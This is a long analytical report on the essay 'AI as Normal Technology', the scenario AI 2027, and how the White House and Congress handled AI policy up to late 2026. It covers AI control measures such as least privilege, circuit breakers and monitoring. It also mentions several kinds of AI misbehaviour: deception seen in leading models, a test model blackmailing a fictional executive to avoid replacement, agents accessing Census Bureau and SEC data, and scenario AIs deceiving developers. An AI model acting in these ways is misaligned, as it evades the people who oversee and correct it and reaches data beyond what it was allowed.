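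Radiology shows how a profession can survive AI that does its central task well. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training as radiologists because AI would outperform radiologists within five years. The Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, has since adopted more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than it did in 2016, according to Prospect. Narayanan finds this striking because nobody has identified a skill at which radiologists still beat AI, and he suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that once a machine can do a task, the price of that task falls and people move to work that machines cannot yet do. On this view, people would still have work even if AI could do every task that was valuable in 2025, because different tasks would have become valuable.

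### Power instead of intelligence

On safety, Narayanan and Kapoor think that "intelligence" is too vague to support predictions about whether AI will escape control. They focus instead on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. People today differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, but can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is one of those tools, so they compare it with people who have AI to help them, and doubt that it will be meaningfully more capable than those people. The distinction between intelligence and power is still central to Narayanan's case, and The Ezra Klein Show titled its October 2026 interview with him *Intelligence Isn't Power*.

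Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely. For a catastrophe to happen, capable systems would also have to gain great power, and people would then have to lose control of them. Those who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can prevent AI from gaining such power, so they concentrate on alignment, which means giving AI aims that match people's own. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on keeping power away from AI.

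Narayanan and Kapoor borrow most of their methods for controlling AI from other kinds of engineering. Under the cybersecurity principle of "least privilege", a system gets access only to what its task requires. Circuit breakers stop it when it crosses a safety limit, and designers can make its actions reversible. Auditors can test a system before its release, and simpler, more reliable AI can monitor a more capable one. Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve every decision, because reviewers soon approve everything automatically, or the company loses business to a less careful competitor. They expect people to spend a growing share of their work telling AI what to do and supervising it.

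They also expect businesses to want this control, since AI that makes too many mistakes is of little use. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and took the lead. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media turned out differently. When a car crashes, people can usually tell which company is responsible, but researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms do. Companies have a commercial reason to be careful mainly when their customers can see the damage, so Narayanan and Kapoor want regulators to gather evidence early in industries where customers can't see it.

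"AI as Normal Technology" argues that the main defences against deliberate misuse should be downstream of the model, at the point where an attacker tries to do harm. Someone planning a phishing attack, which tricks people into giving away passwords, may ask AI for a persuasive email. The model cannot determine whether the email is for fraud or marketing. But an email filter can still catch it, a browser can block the fraudulent website, and an employee who has learned to be suspicious can recognise the scam. Because it favours such defences, the essay opposes most nonproliferation policies, which would limit who can have powerful AI.

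Narayanan and Kapoor think the same defences would help against a misaligned AI. They also doubt that anyone would ever give an important job to a system that interpreted instructions in a dangerously literal way. If a company told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and the robot broke traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, the company would shut it down and redesign it. Some systems might behave well in tests and badly later, and researchers have already seen some deception in leading models. Narayanan and Kapoor call this an engineering problem, and note that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI to detect deception.

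Alexander replied with a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who said that a good password will probably protect a person from everyone except the Israeli intelligence service Mossad, and that nothing will protect them from Mossad. Alexander compared a hostile superintelligence to Mossad, and phishing filters to the password. Intelligence agencies know they face such opponents, so they also make sure their own staff are loyal, which is their version of alignment. Alexander agreed that control is valuable while AI is close to human level, because it gives people time to find something better. But he thought it would fail against far more capable systems, and that defensive AI would not help if it was also misaligned.

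In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor repeat that control without alignment is possible, and add that it does not seem particularly hard or seem to require scientific breakthroughs. This does not answer Alexander's objection, which concerns a kind of system they do not expect to exist. The disagreement therefore depends on how far AI can surpass people who have its help.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Chance plays a large part in both, and they thought human performance was already close to the limit. They found existing tests of persuasion unconvincing because the subjects had little to lose. In one, the most that an AI could persuade people to do was give a £20 bonus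 to charity.

Alexander saw no reason to put the limit of forecasting ability at the human level. He argued that someone writing in 1980 would have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters, while someone writing in 2010 would have chosen the gifted amateurs known as superforecasters. He added that evolution had never selected people for forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that he had missed their premise that human ability comes from tools and training and has no fixed biological ceiling. Better polling, they said, would improve forecasts by both people and AI. They deny that forecasting resembles chess, where huge amounts of fast calculation are decisive.

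"AI as Normal Technology" may well be right about elections. Alexander himself thought the example was well chosen, and that forecasting was more likely to be near its limit than, say, energy generation. But an AI that was far better than people at finding flaws in software could do great damage even if it predicted elections no better than they do.

### Whether a reader can accept half the argument

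In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor warn against mixing their worldview with that of AI 2027. But they also write that their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, so a reader can consistently accept one without the other. Someone who expects AI to spread slowly but doubts that people can control it seems to be mixing the two worldviews in the way they advise against.

"AI as Normal Technology" does require the reader to first accept a few basic premises, notably that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible. A reader who agrees with that but doubts the essay's safety argument will worry about accidents and misuse, and remains within its worldview. Without that premise, the essay's warning against mixing the two worldviews has some force, because nobody can consistently believe both that AI will soon sweep aside every institution and that institutions will hold it back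 for decades.

Despite the warning, one mixture of views is consistent. A person might expect hospitals and factories to need decades to adapt, and also expect an AI company to lose control of a system in its own laboratory within a few years, since the loss of control would not depend on the technology having spread. Alexander also expects a superintelligence to remove the obstacles in the wider economy, but a person can share his fear of losing control in the laboratory without believing that.

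In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues treated the issues as separate when they drew a chart with two axes. One shows how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society, and the other how seriously they take the bottlenecks. They think many AI company heads and some of the industry's strongest critics take only the potential seriously, while other people see the bottlenecks clearly but treat existing institutions as fixed. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both the potential and the bottlenecks seriously. If AI speeds up drug discovery and clinical trials become the bottleneck, they would ask how to make trials faster.

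The two arguments are linked by a human bottleneck, which Narayanan described in a 2026 note about a chart of how much research work AI was doing at Anthropic. He predicted that AI would eventually take over every task that people can specify clearly, leaving people with the essential but hard-to-formalise work between those tasks. This bottleneck slows progress and gives people enough occasions to check on AI and stay in control. Narayanan wrote that "full RSI", a closed loop of recursive self-improvement, could upset this balance, and that it was a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses.

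A reader can accept either argument without the other, but AI that could do research without people could undermine both. The need for human researchers would no longer slow progress in the laboratory, and the public would lose a safeguard.

### How readers took the word "normal"

Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean that people should treat AI as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies. Many people assumed the word meant unimportant, but Narayanan and Kapoor had compared AI to electricity in their second sentence, and they place their expectations about its effect on jobs towards the more aggressive end of economists' predictions. In their guide, they say that "AI as Technology" would have been the better title in an ideal world, but would not have shown what they were arguing against.

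A normal technology can still have unpredictable effects. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI companions surprised most observers, as did "AI psychosis", a mental health problem they link to chatbots' tendency to flatter users. The election manipulation that many had predicted did not happen. They think social effects are harder to foresee than technical progress, and that this makes AI a more serious challenge for governments, which will have to react quickly to things nobody expected.

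The misunderstanding lasted. Ethan Zuckerman, though deeply sympathetic to the argument, wrote in Prospect that the word "normal" worried him. A participant in the online discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* thought the answer was probably yes. More than a year after publication, Thompson (2026) was still explaining in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that the essay had not called AI boring.

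Paul Ohm, reviewing their work for the legal journal Jotwell in June 2026, thought the ambiguity was useful. People with very different concerns, from scholars of racial bias to state legislators, could unite behind the phrase. The phrase also put the burden of proof on those who say that AI will be unlike any earlier technology. But Ohm thought Narayanan and Kapoor rely too much on resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, and pay too little attention to the few companies that AI is making more powerful. An official can reasonably start with that burden of proof, but waiting for proof could do great harm if AI 2027 is right.

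The readers who began to agree with the essay after GPT-5 disappointed them had misread it as a prediction that AI would stop improving. Narayanan and Kapoor asked how good these readers' evidence could have been if one product changed their minds, and said that a breakthrough the next day should not change them back. They regarded GPT-5 as something of a success because OpenAI had concentrated on making it easier to use. GPT-5 automatically switched to extended reasoning when needed, which greatly increased the use of a feature that most people had ignored.

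Narayanan and Kapoor call their central claim very weak and say it strikes many readers as almost a tautology. If neither a disappointing model nor an impressive one counts for or against it, it has to be tested against what people do with AI. They accept this and plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into an early warning system for abilities that could transform particular fields. They write that their claims about the other barriers will face a much harder test once agents have those abilities.

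## The White House, from Vance's reading of AI 2027 to the 2026 executive orders

The clearest sign that AI 2027 or "AI as Normal Technology" reached the White House is a remark Vice President JD Vance made to Ross Douthat in May 2025. The Trump administration's later AI decisions are much harder to connect to either one, and several have better-documented causes.

### Vance on the pause and on China

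Douthat's *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025) appeared on 21 May, six days after his conversation with Kokotajlo. He and Vance spoke in Rome, where Pope Leo XIV had just taken office, mostly about faith, immigration and trade. Near the end, they turned to AI. Douthat asked how likely Vance thought a profound economic revolution was during the administration's term, and how much he worried about the dangers, since the previous guest had prophesied imminent doom.

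On the economy, Vance sounded more like Narayanan and Kapoor than like that guest. He said people in the 1970s had predicted that cash machines would put bank tellers out of work, but there were now more tellers than before, doing more productive work. He expected truck drivers to fare similarly, and agreed with Douthat that this was a relatively slow pace of change.

He was more worried about AI's other effects. He said teenagers might come to prefer chatbots to other people, and the country could wake up "in a world where there is no cybersecurity", with nobody's bank account safe. He then mentioned that he had read the paper by Douthat's previous guest but had not listened to the podcast. Neither man named AI 2027 or Kokotajlo.

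Douthat then asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, and brought up the arms race as a reason it might not. Vance said he didn't know. If America paused and China did not, he said, Americans might end up "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI", meaning AI run by the People's Republic of China. He hoped the Pope would provide moral leadership on AI, because he did not think the American government was equipped to.

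Readers of the scenario drew opposite conclusions from this. Some thought the scenario had failed completely, because Vance had read a story in which racing kills everyone and still thought of a pause mainly as a way to lose to China. Others found it remarkable that a vice president would treat a pause as conceivable. They argued that Washington had approached every new technology as a contest with China for over a decade, so it was a very good result for one piece of writing that he hadn't dismissed the idea.

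The favourable reading gives AI 2027 slightly too much credit, because Douthat raised the idea of a pause and Vance only declined to rule it out. Vance also seems to have missed the story's lesson about China. In the race ending, Chinese leaders ask for a pause and the American president turns them down, whereas Vance imagined China refusing one. But a short answer at the end of an hour-long interview is weak evidence that the scenario failed to influence him.

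The interview reaches the first level of traction, because Vance identified the text and said he had read it. No evidence links his reading to a decision, and it is doubtful that he took any ideas from the text. He was already reluctant to slow AI down before the scenario came out in April 2025. At a summit in Paris that February, he warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry (Fortune, 2025). Fear of AI-assisted hacking was also common before the scenario came out.

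### The AI Action Plan of July 2025

Two months later the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*. Its web page, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, describes a race for global dominance in which whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set the world's standards. In AI 2027, by contrast, whoever first automates AI research wins the race. A country builds the largest ecosystem by getting other people to use its products. According to CIO Dive, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had told an Amazon conference in Washington that he wanted the world to adopt American technology as its standard, and had complained that the industry was losing a battle over public perception to "AI doomerism".

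Much of the plan fits the emphasis on diffusion in "AI as Normal Technology". Its section on adoption says that AI is held back more by slow uptake in large, established organisations than by a shortage of good models, and gives healthcare as an example. The proposed remedies include regulatory sandboxes, in which firms can try out AI under relaxed rules, and studies of how much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks, which Narayanan would call uplift studies. The plan also encourages open-weight models and lets developers decide whether to release them.

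Other provisions make more sense if dangerous capabilities could arrive suddenly. Government evaluators are to test how much leading models would help with cyberattacks or with making chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The plan supports research into interpreting and controlling AI, on the grounds that even developers understand their most advanced systems poorly. It also provides for stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders, highly secure data centres for military and intelligence work, and better enforcement of chip export controls.

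The job of testing models went to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The office had been called the AI Safety Institute until shortly before, and Blaze Media described the new name as "a symbolic but telling move", but it kept a good deal of its safety work.

These two groups of provisions don't conflict. An official can want hospitals to use more AI and also want to know whether a new model could help someone make a weapon. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose most limits on who may have powerful models, but they don't object to testing the models.

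The plan resembles the essay closely enough to suggest influence, but the dates make that less likely. The plan's three pillars (innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security) derive from an executive order that Trump signed in January 2025, and the plan also drew on more than 10,000 public comments, according to Blaze Media. Comments closed on 15 March, before either text appeared, though officials could still have read both while drafting. In an interview with Dean Ball, the plan's organising author, Statecraft asked about getting a document through the many agencies that have a say in it. With so many contributors, a provision is unlikely to reflect what one of them had been reading. The plan therefore shares ideas with both texts, which is the weak form of the second level, but there is no particular reason to credit either text for them.

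### Sacks and Krishnan after GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. That Saturday, Sacks wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong", as Axios reported in *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). The economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted the whole post under the title *David Sacks is correct* (2025).

Sacks rejected the prediction of a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model would use its intelligence to improve itself, leave the others behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. He saw five American companies whose models had similar test scores and kept overtaking one another, which he thought should be impossible during a takeoff. The models were also specialising, some in coding or mathematics and some in personality. He called the situation "Goldilocks", though he conceded that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change".

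He named neither AI 2027 nor any other text. The takeoff he described is roughly the plot of AI 2027, but the idea is much older. His post came too early to be a good argument against that scenario in particular. The scenario's explosive phase begins only in 2027, so the fact that five companies were about even in August 2025 is little evidence of whether one of them would pull ahead two years later.

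The rest of the post is closer to "AI as Normal Technology". Sacks expected many specialised applications to solve "last mile" problems, rather than one superintelligence to capture all the value. People would still have to set an AI's goals, give it context and check its output, so he thought predictions of mass job loss were "as overhyped as AGI itself". Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he feared concentrated power and welcomed open models, which he said offered 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost.

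Sacks credited the point about human supervision to the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who says that AI works "middle-to-middle" and not end to end. That makes Sacks's use of the point poor evidence for the essay's influence. He also based his case on the latest models, which Narayanan and Kapoor had told their new admirers not to do.

Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, went further. He wrote on X that the "notion of imminent AGI" had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". He promised to write about it separately, but did not define "imminent" or cite the essay. On most readings of that word, his claim was far too strong. GPT-5 was weak evidence about the following six months and weaker still about 2028 or 2031, the years by which the AI 2027 team had thought AGI was as likely as not to arrive. OpenAI had also chosen to make GPT-5 cheap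 and fast instead of as large as possible, so it was a poor guide to what a larger model could do.

Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* predicted that policymakers would adopt the story of an AI slowdown and that preparing for transformative AI would come to seem less urgent, even though progress was still fast. Official statements over the following months were consistent with this. In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a summit in New Delhi that Vance had sought to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). In March Trump proposed a national framework for AI legislation covering children, communities, creators, free speech, innovation and the workforce, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on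 AI in national security. But GPT-5's launch may explain little of this, since Kratsios was quoting a speech that Vance had given six months before the model came out.

### The order that Trump called off in May 2026

AI systems that could find and exploit software flaws changed the administration's position. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its model Claude Mythos from general release because it was so good at hacking. Scripps News traced the pressure for government vetting to alarm among banks and other institutions. By May, officials had drafted an executive order under which companies could voluntarily show the government new models before release. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) attributed the draft to concern that systems like Mythos could endanger national security and the economy.

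Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, with technology executives present, but called off the signing a few hours beforehand. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, xAI's Elon Musk and Sacks had all spoken to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). A source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation", that Sacks hated the order too, and that it was "just something doomers wanted". Sacks had given up his post as AI adviser in late March and was lobbying from outside. Fortune (2026) described reported attempts to get members of Vance's staff to raise objections with Trump as well.

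Some anonymous sources in Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) gave another explanation, that several chief executives could not attend the ceremony. The draft also had practical problems. It gave the Treasury a leading role in finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, which is normally the job of the government's cybersecurity and standards agencies. It asked for access to models up to 90 days before release, and an industry source wondered whether companies could share a model with allied governments for their own tests during that time. The industry was also divided over the order. OpenAI reportedly supported it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026).

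The evidence that lobbying changed this decision is far stronger than any evidence that AI 2027 or the essay influenced it. Three people with known objections spoke to the president, and within hours he did what they wanted. The reporting relies on anonymous sources, and Trump might have balked without any calls, but the third level of traction requires this sort of evidence. The remark about doomers suggests that the scenario may even have been a handicap, because an opponent of a modest cybersecurity order found it useful to associate the order with people who fear superintelligence.

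### What Trump signed in June

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, twelve days after the cancelled ceremony. It requested a month of early access instead of 90 days, as Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported, but kept most of the draft. Sacks reportedly agreed to the order once the period was shorter, after a White House meeting the day before with the secretaries of the Treasury and defence.

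One of the two main parts of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives agencies 30 days to strengthen the government's own computer systems and make defensive AI tools easier to obtain for places such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The order also directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse, which companies may join voluntarily, to find software flaws, confirm them and coordinate repairs.

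The other part concerns the models. Within 60 days, officials must develop a classified test of how good a model is at hacking and set the score at which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. Developers' participation is voluntary. Under a separate clause, the order cannot be read as authorising any compulsory licence or permit to develop or release a model.

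Parts of the order might seem familiar to a reader of AI 2027, in which defence officials also care most about hacking. The similarity makes the scenario look perceptive about officials, but it doesn't mean they had learned from it. The order leaves out the scenario's central fear. The classified test measures only hacking skill, so a model that could automate AI research, or that had deceived its developers, would not qualify on those grounds.

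The 30 days also count back from the date when a company shares the model with outsiders. A company could ask officials to assess a model still in development, but if it used the model only for its own research, the 30-day period would never apply. In AI 2027, OpenBrain uses this gap to keep its models from Britain's safety institute. If AI 2027 had shaped the order, the drafters would probably have addressed internal use.

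The order matches "AI as Normal Technology" more closely. It rejects licensing, and much of it concerns patching software and helping likely victims, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by defending downstream of the model. But the administration disliked regulation and had just been alarmed about hacking, so it would probably have chosen the same policies without their essay. Security agencies have coordinated software repairs for years, and the companies had their own reasons to oppose licences. No available account of the order's drafting mentions the essay.

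The timing of the administration's shift points clearly to Mythos as the cause. In March its priorities for legislation did not include dangerous capabilities. Mythos then appeared, and by May the administration had a draft order on early access to models. AI 2027 and "AI as Normal Technology" had already been available for about a year.

### A confidential framework and a new name for AI

By the summer, influence was passing from the officials most closely associated with dismissing AGI to a broader group that included the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Sacks had stepped back from daily involvement and Krishnan was preparing to leave, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

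The framework for testing models met its 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. That month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accessed data at the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

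On 29 September Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the change as the start of a new era. Federal agencies are to use the new name, or "SI", in official communications, according to Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Trump's science adviser got 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

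Under the order, the word covers even an ordinary chatbot, so its use is not a victory for AI 2027. The government adopted the vocabulary without the claim that goes with it, which made it harder for officials to talk about what AI 2027 warns of. The order's use of the word also doesn't show where the government got it, since researchers and companies had used it for years.

The same day, the administration announced a voluntary safety accord with the leading AI companies. Trump had met executives including Musk, Zuckerberg, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Sundar Pichai of Google, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*. Vance praised working with companies instead of regulating them, Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

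Vance had sounded less comfortable a few weeks earlier, when he told a Christian podcaster that there was "some really, really weird spiritual dark energy" around certain uses of AI. He was uneasy about people treating AI as a person, according to Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026), which also reported the quote. This continued the worry about teenagers and chatbots that he had expressed in Rome, and had little to do with Kokotajlo's concerns. More than a year after reading AI 2027, Vance was still troubled by AI and opposed to regulating the companies that make it.

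A new "super intelligence" task force had to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions" (Curi, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, 2026). On 3 December 2026, its chairs and the company leaders agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's main goals. Companies have until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

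The companies clearly influenced this arrangement, since they are parties to it and helped set its deadlines. Neither the accord nor the June order gives the government power to stop a release. Someone who believes AI 2027 would find that alarming. Narayanan and Kapoor would mind it much less, because they oppose licensing, but they do want companies to be open about their models. The public cannot read the testing framework, which is hard to defend on either account.

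## The US Congress, from the June 2025 superintelligence hearing to the bills of late 2026

In June 2025, a House committee questioned witnesses about superintelligence in the same week that Congress seemed ready to stop the states from regulating AI at all. By December 2026, members of Congress had proposed binding rules for AI companies, while the White House relied on the companies' promises. One proposal would have let the government limit how fast a company's models improve, a power that makes little sense unless something like AI 2027 could happen. None of these rules had become law by then.

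### The hearing of 25 June 2025

The House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party called its hearing that day "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". Much of it concerned smuggled chips, electricity and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, but several members also asked about superintelligence and AI that people cannot control. Nobody mentioned AI 2027 or "AI as Normal Technology", according to the official transcript, House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025).

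Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now works for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told the committee that America was in two races with China. He wanted America to win the first, which was for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage. The second was towards superintelligence, and he described it as humanity against time because people might lose control of such a system. He asked Congress to set up a classified programme to test AI for this risk and for its usefulness as a weapon. He also said America should consider a narrow dialogue with China about uncontrollable systems if they seemed imminent.

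Officials in AI 2027 treat these two races as one, which is why they keep ignoring the evidence about Agent-4. But Beall did not need the scenario to distinguish them. He cited Nobel laureates, winners of the Turing Award in computer science, and AI developers who were said to be buying bunkers. He also called for "adoption and diffusion" of American AI. "Diffusion" was already a common word in Washington because the Biden administration's export controls on AI, which another member brought up at the hearing, were known as the diffusion rule. Beall's phrase therefore need not have come from "AI as Normal Technology", though it might sound like it.

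Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* and said he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to comply with laws that apply to humans. He thought no company, American or Chinese, should release an AI before people knew it was safe. In AI 2027, the company OpenBrain has a similar aim for its AIs but cannot tell whether it has succeeded. A rule about release would also have come too late in that scenario, because Agent-4 becomes dangerous while it is still inside the company.

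Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, got closer to the mechanism in AI 2027. He understood that AI would soon be able to do its own research and development, sometimes in ways people could not control, and he asked how America could benefit from this and keep it from China. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had already described a test in which one of the company's models tried to blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. He told Moran that nobody would want such a system to design its own successor. Beall said that an AGI able to build its successors was "the very clear red line in which the danger starts". Moran agreed and added that America had to win the race, but he did not say what should happen if an American company reached that line first.

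Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own AI systems, and whether a loss of control by any country, including the United States, could create an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. AI 2027 describes such a loss of control, in which China's AI betrays its government. Tokuda had run out of time, so she asked the witnesses to answer in writing.

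These exchanges share ideas with AI 2027, but a member who left the hearing worried about 2027 could have got the date directly from Clark. He said that "powerful AI", which he compared to a country of geniuses in a data centre, could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027.

Thomas Mahnken, a defence strategist who heads the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, was much more cautious about predictions. He said it was difficult, if not impossible, to know how AI would develop, how people would adopt it and what the consequences would be. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he treated invention and adoption as separate and thought a country's institutions and culture influenced adoption. But he declined to make predictions, whereas they use the history of technology to predict that AI will spread slowly.

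Mahnken also drew a different lesson from the uncertainty, and worried more that Americans would move too slowly because they were thinking about everything that could go wrong. He wanted the government to create demand for AI in areas vital to security and the economy rather than leave everything to the market. When Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked which norms an international agreement on military AI should include, Mahnken said the world was very far from such an agreement because so much about AI was uncertain.

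The committee heard something like both accounts when it turned to jobs. Clark told Shontel Brown, an Ohio Democrat, that AI so far mostly made people more productive, especially in programming and office paperwork. He suggested collecting data on its use, much as the census asks manufacturers how many robot arms they buy. Such data would fairly test the claims about adoption in "AI as Normal Technology". Beall feared that people would become unemployable, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect that there will be new work for them to move to.

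### The attempt to bar state AI laws

The Senate was meanwhile considering a provision, backed by Ted Cruz of Texas, to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. It was part of a large budget bill that had passed the House by one vote in an earlier version. Senate rules limit what such a bill may contain, so the Commerce Committee rewrote the provision to make federal broadband money depend on compliance, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported. By the week of the hearing, the Senate parliamentarian reportedly wanted it made clear that a state breaking the moratorium would lose only its share of a new $500 million, not of the whole $42.5 billion programme. With less money at stake, California and New York might have decided to regulate anyway.

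Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* called the members' grasp of AI at the hearing remarkable and said the moratorium showed no such understanding. The two are easier to reconcile than the article suggests, because sixteen members attended the hearing, and the moratorium was a small part of a tax and spending bill, so a vote for the bill was a poor guide to anyone's view of AI. Both sides could also appeal to the race with China. Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, asked the witnesses whether a patchwork of state laws would make that race harder to win.

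Beall called this a really tough question. He said thousands of state bills would slow American companies down, but the public wanted guardrails, and the ideal was a federal law that replaced the states' laws. Someone who fears superintelligence can therefore favour overriding state laws if Congress replaces them, which the moratorium would not have done. Clark also preferred a federal law, but wanted states to remain free to act until there was one. He expected transformative AI within about 18 months, and the moratorium would have lasted ten years.

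Moulton argued that Congress was only now recognizing the dangers of social media, 20 years after its invention, and that it could learn from what the states tried. His argument did not depend on how soon powerful AI would arrive. It fits well with "AI as Normal Technology", since Narayanan and Kapoor want society to intervene at many points and expect harms that nobody has foreseen.

The Senate voted almost unanimously that summer to remove the moratorium, according to Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025). The hearing probably made little difference. The Republican senators Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul had reportedly asked their leader that same day to drop the moratorium, and the Republican governor of Arkansas had attacked it in the *Washington Post*. States could then continue with their own bills. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that several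 of those on the most advanced AI had shifted from liability towards transparency.

### From testing models to suspending them

In the first important federal bill after the moratorium's defeat, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a federal programme to evaluate AI, much like the one Beall had requested. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) was based on the premise that AI was advancing towards "human-level capabilities in virtually all domains". Officials would report on whether models could copy themselves, scheme against the people in charge of them or automate AI development, and then recommend standards, possibly including licences.

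A reader of AI 2027 would recognise every item on that list. But AI companies and safety researchers had been studying the same behaviours for years, and the programme is more likely to have been modelled on Beall's request than on a fictional scenario.

Congress became much more active after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dated a remarkable shift in the debate to that announcement. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, developers would have had national duties similar to those in the strictest states, with fines of up to $1 million per violation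 per day, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*.

The draft also incorporated earlier bills on workforce training, education, fraud and the energy efficiency of data centres, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. Such measures help people and institutions adapt, which Narayanan and Kapoor think is most of the work, so the draft could serve both accounts. Its critics objected mainly to its effect on the states. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for advanced AI, but thought it would do more harm than good as written.

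On 23 July, seven weeks after publishing the draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act. The post *Congress moves at tech pace* called this fast for Congress on any subject. The bill would let the government suspend a model's development as well as its deployment, and would override only new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. The same day, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

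Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state laws.

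Some sponsors explained why they had acted. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that he had been hearing about an "existential threat to humankind" for years and had spent four years learning from experts, researchers and companies, many of them in his state. He also pointed to AI agents that developers had lost control of and to Congress's failure to regulate social media.

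The clearest case is the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to track how well AI systems can research and develop their successors. AI systems building better AI systems is the central mechanism of AI 2027. But Rep. Whitesides's office attributes the bill to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to help develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research. The third level of traction requires evidence such as a sponsor's own account of why he acted, and this sponsor's account credits *Pacing the Frontier*. AI 2027 may have influenced some of the people who signed the statement, but the sponsor's explanation does not rely on it.

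### The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals

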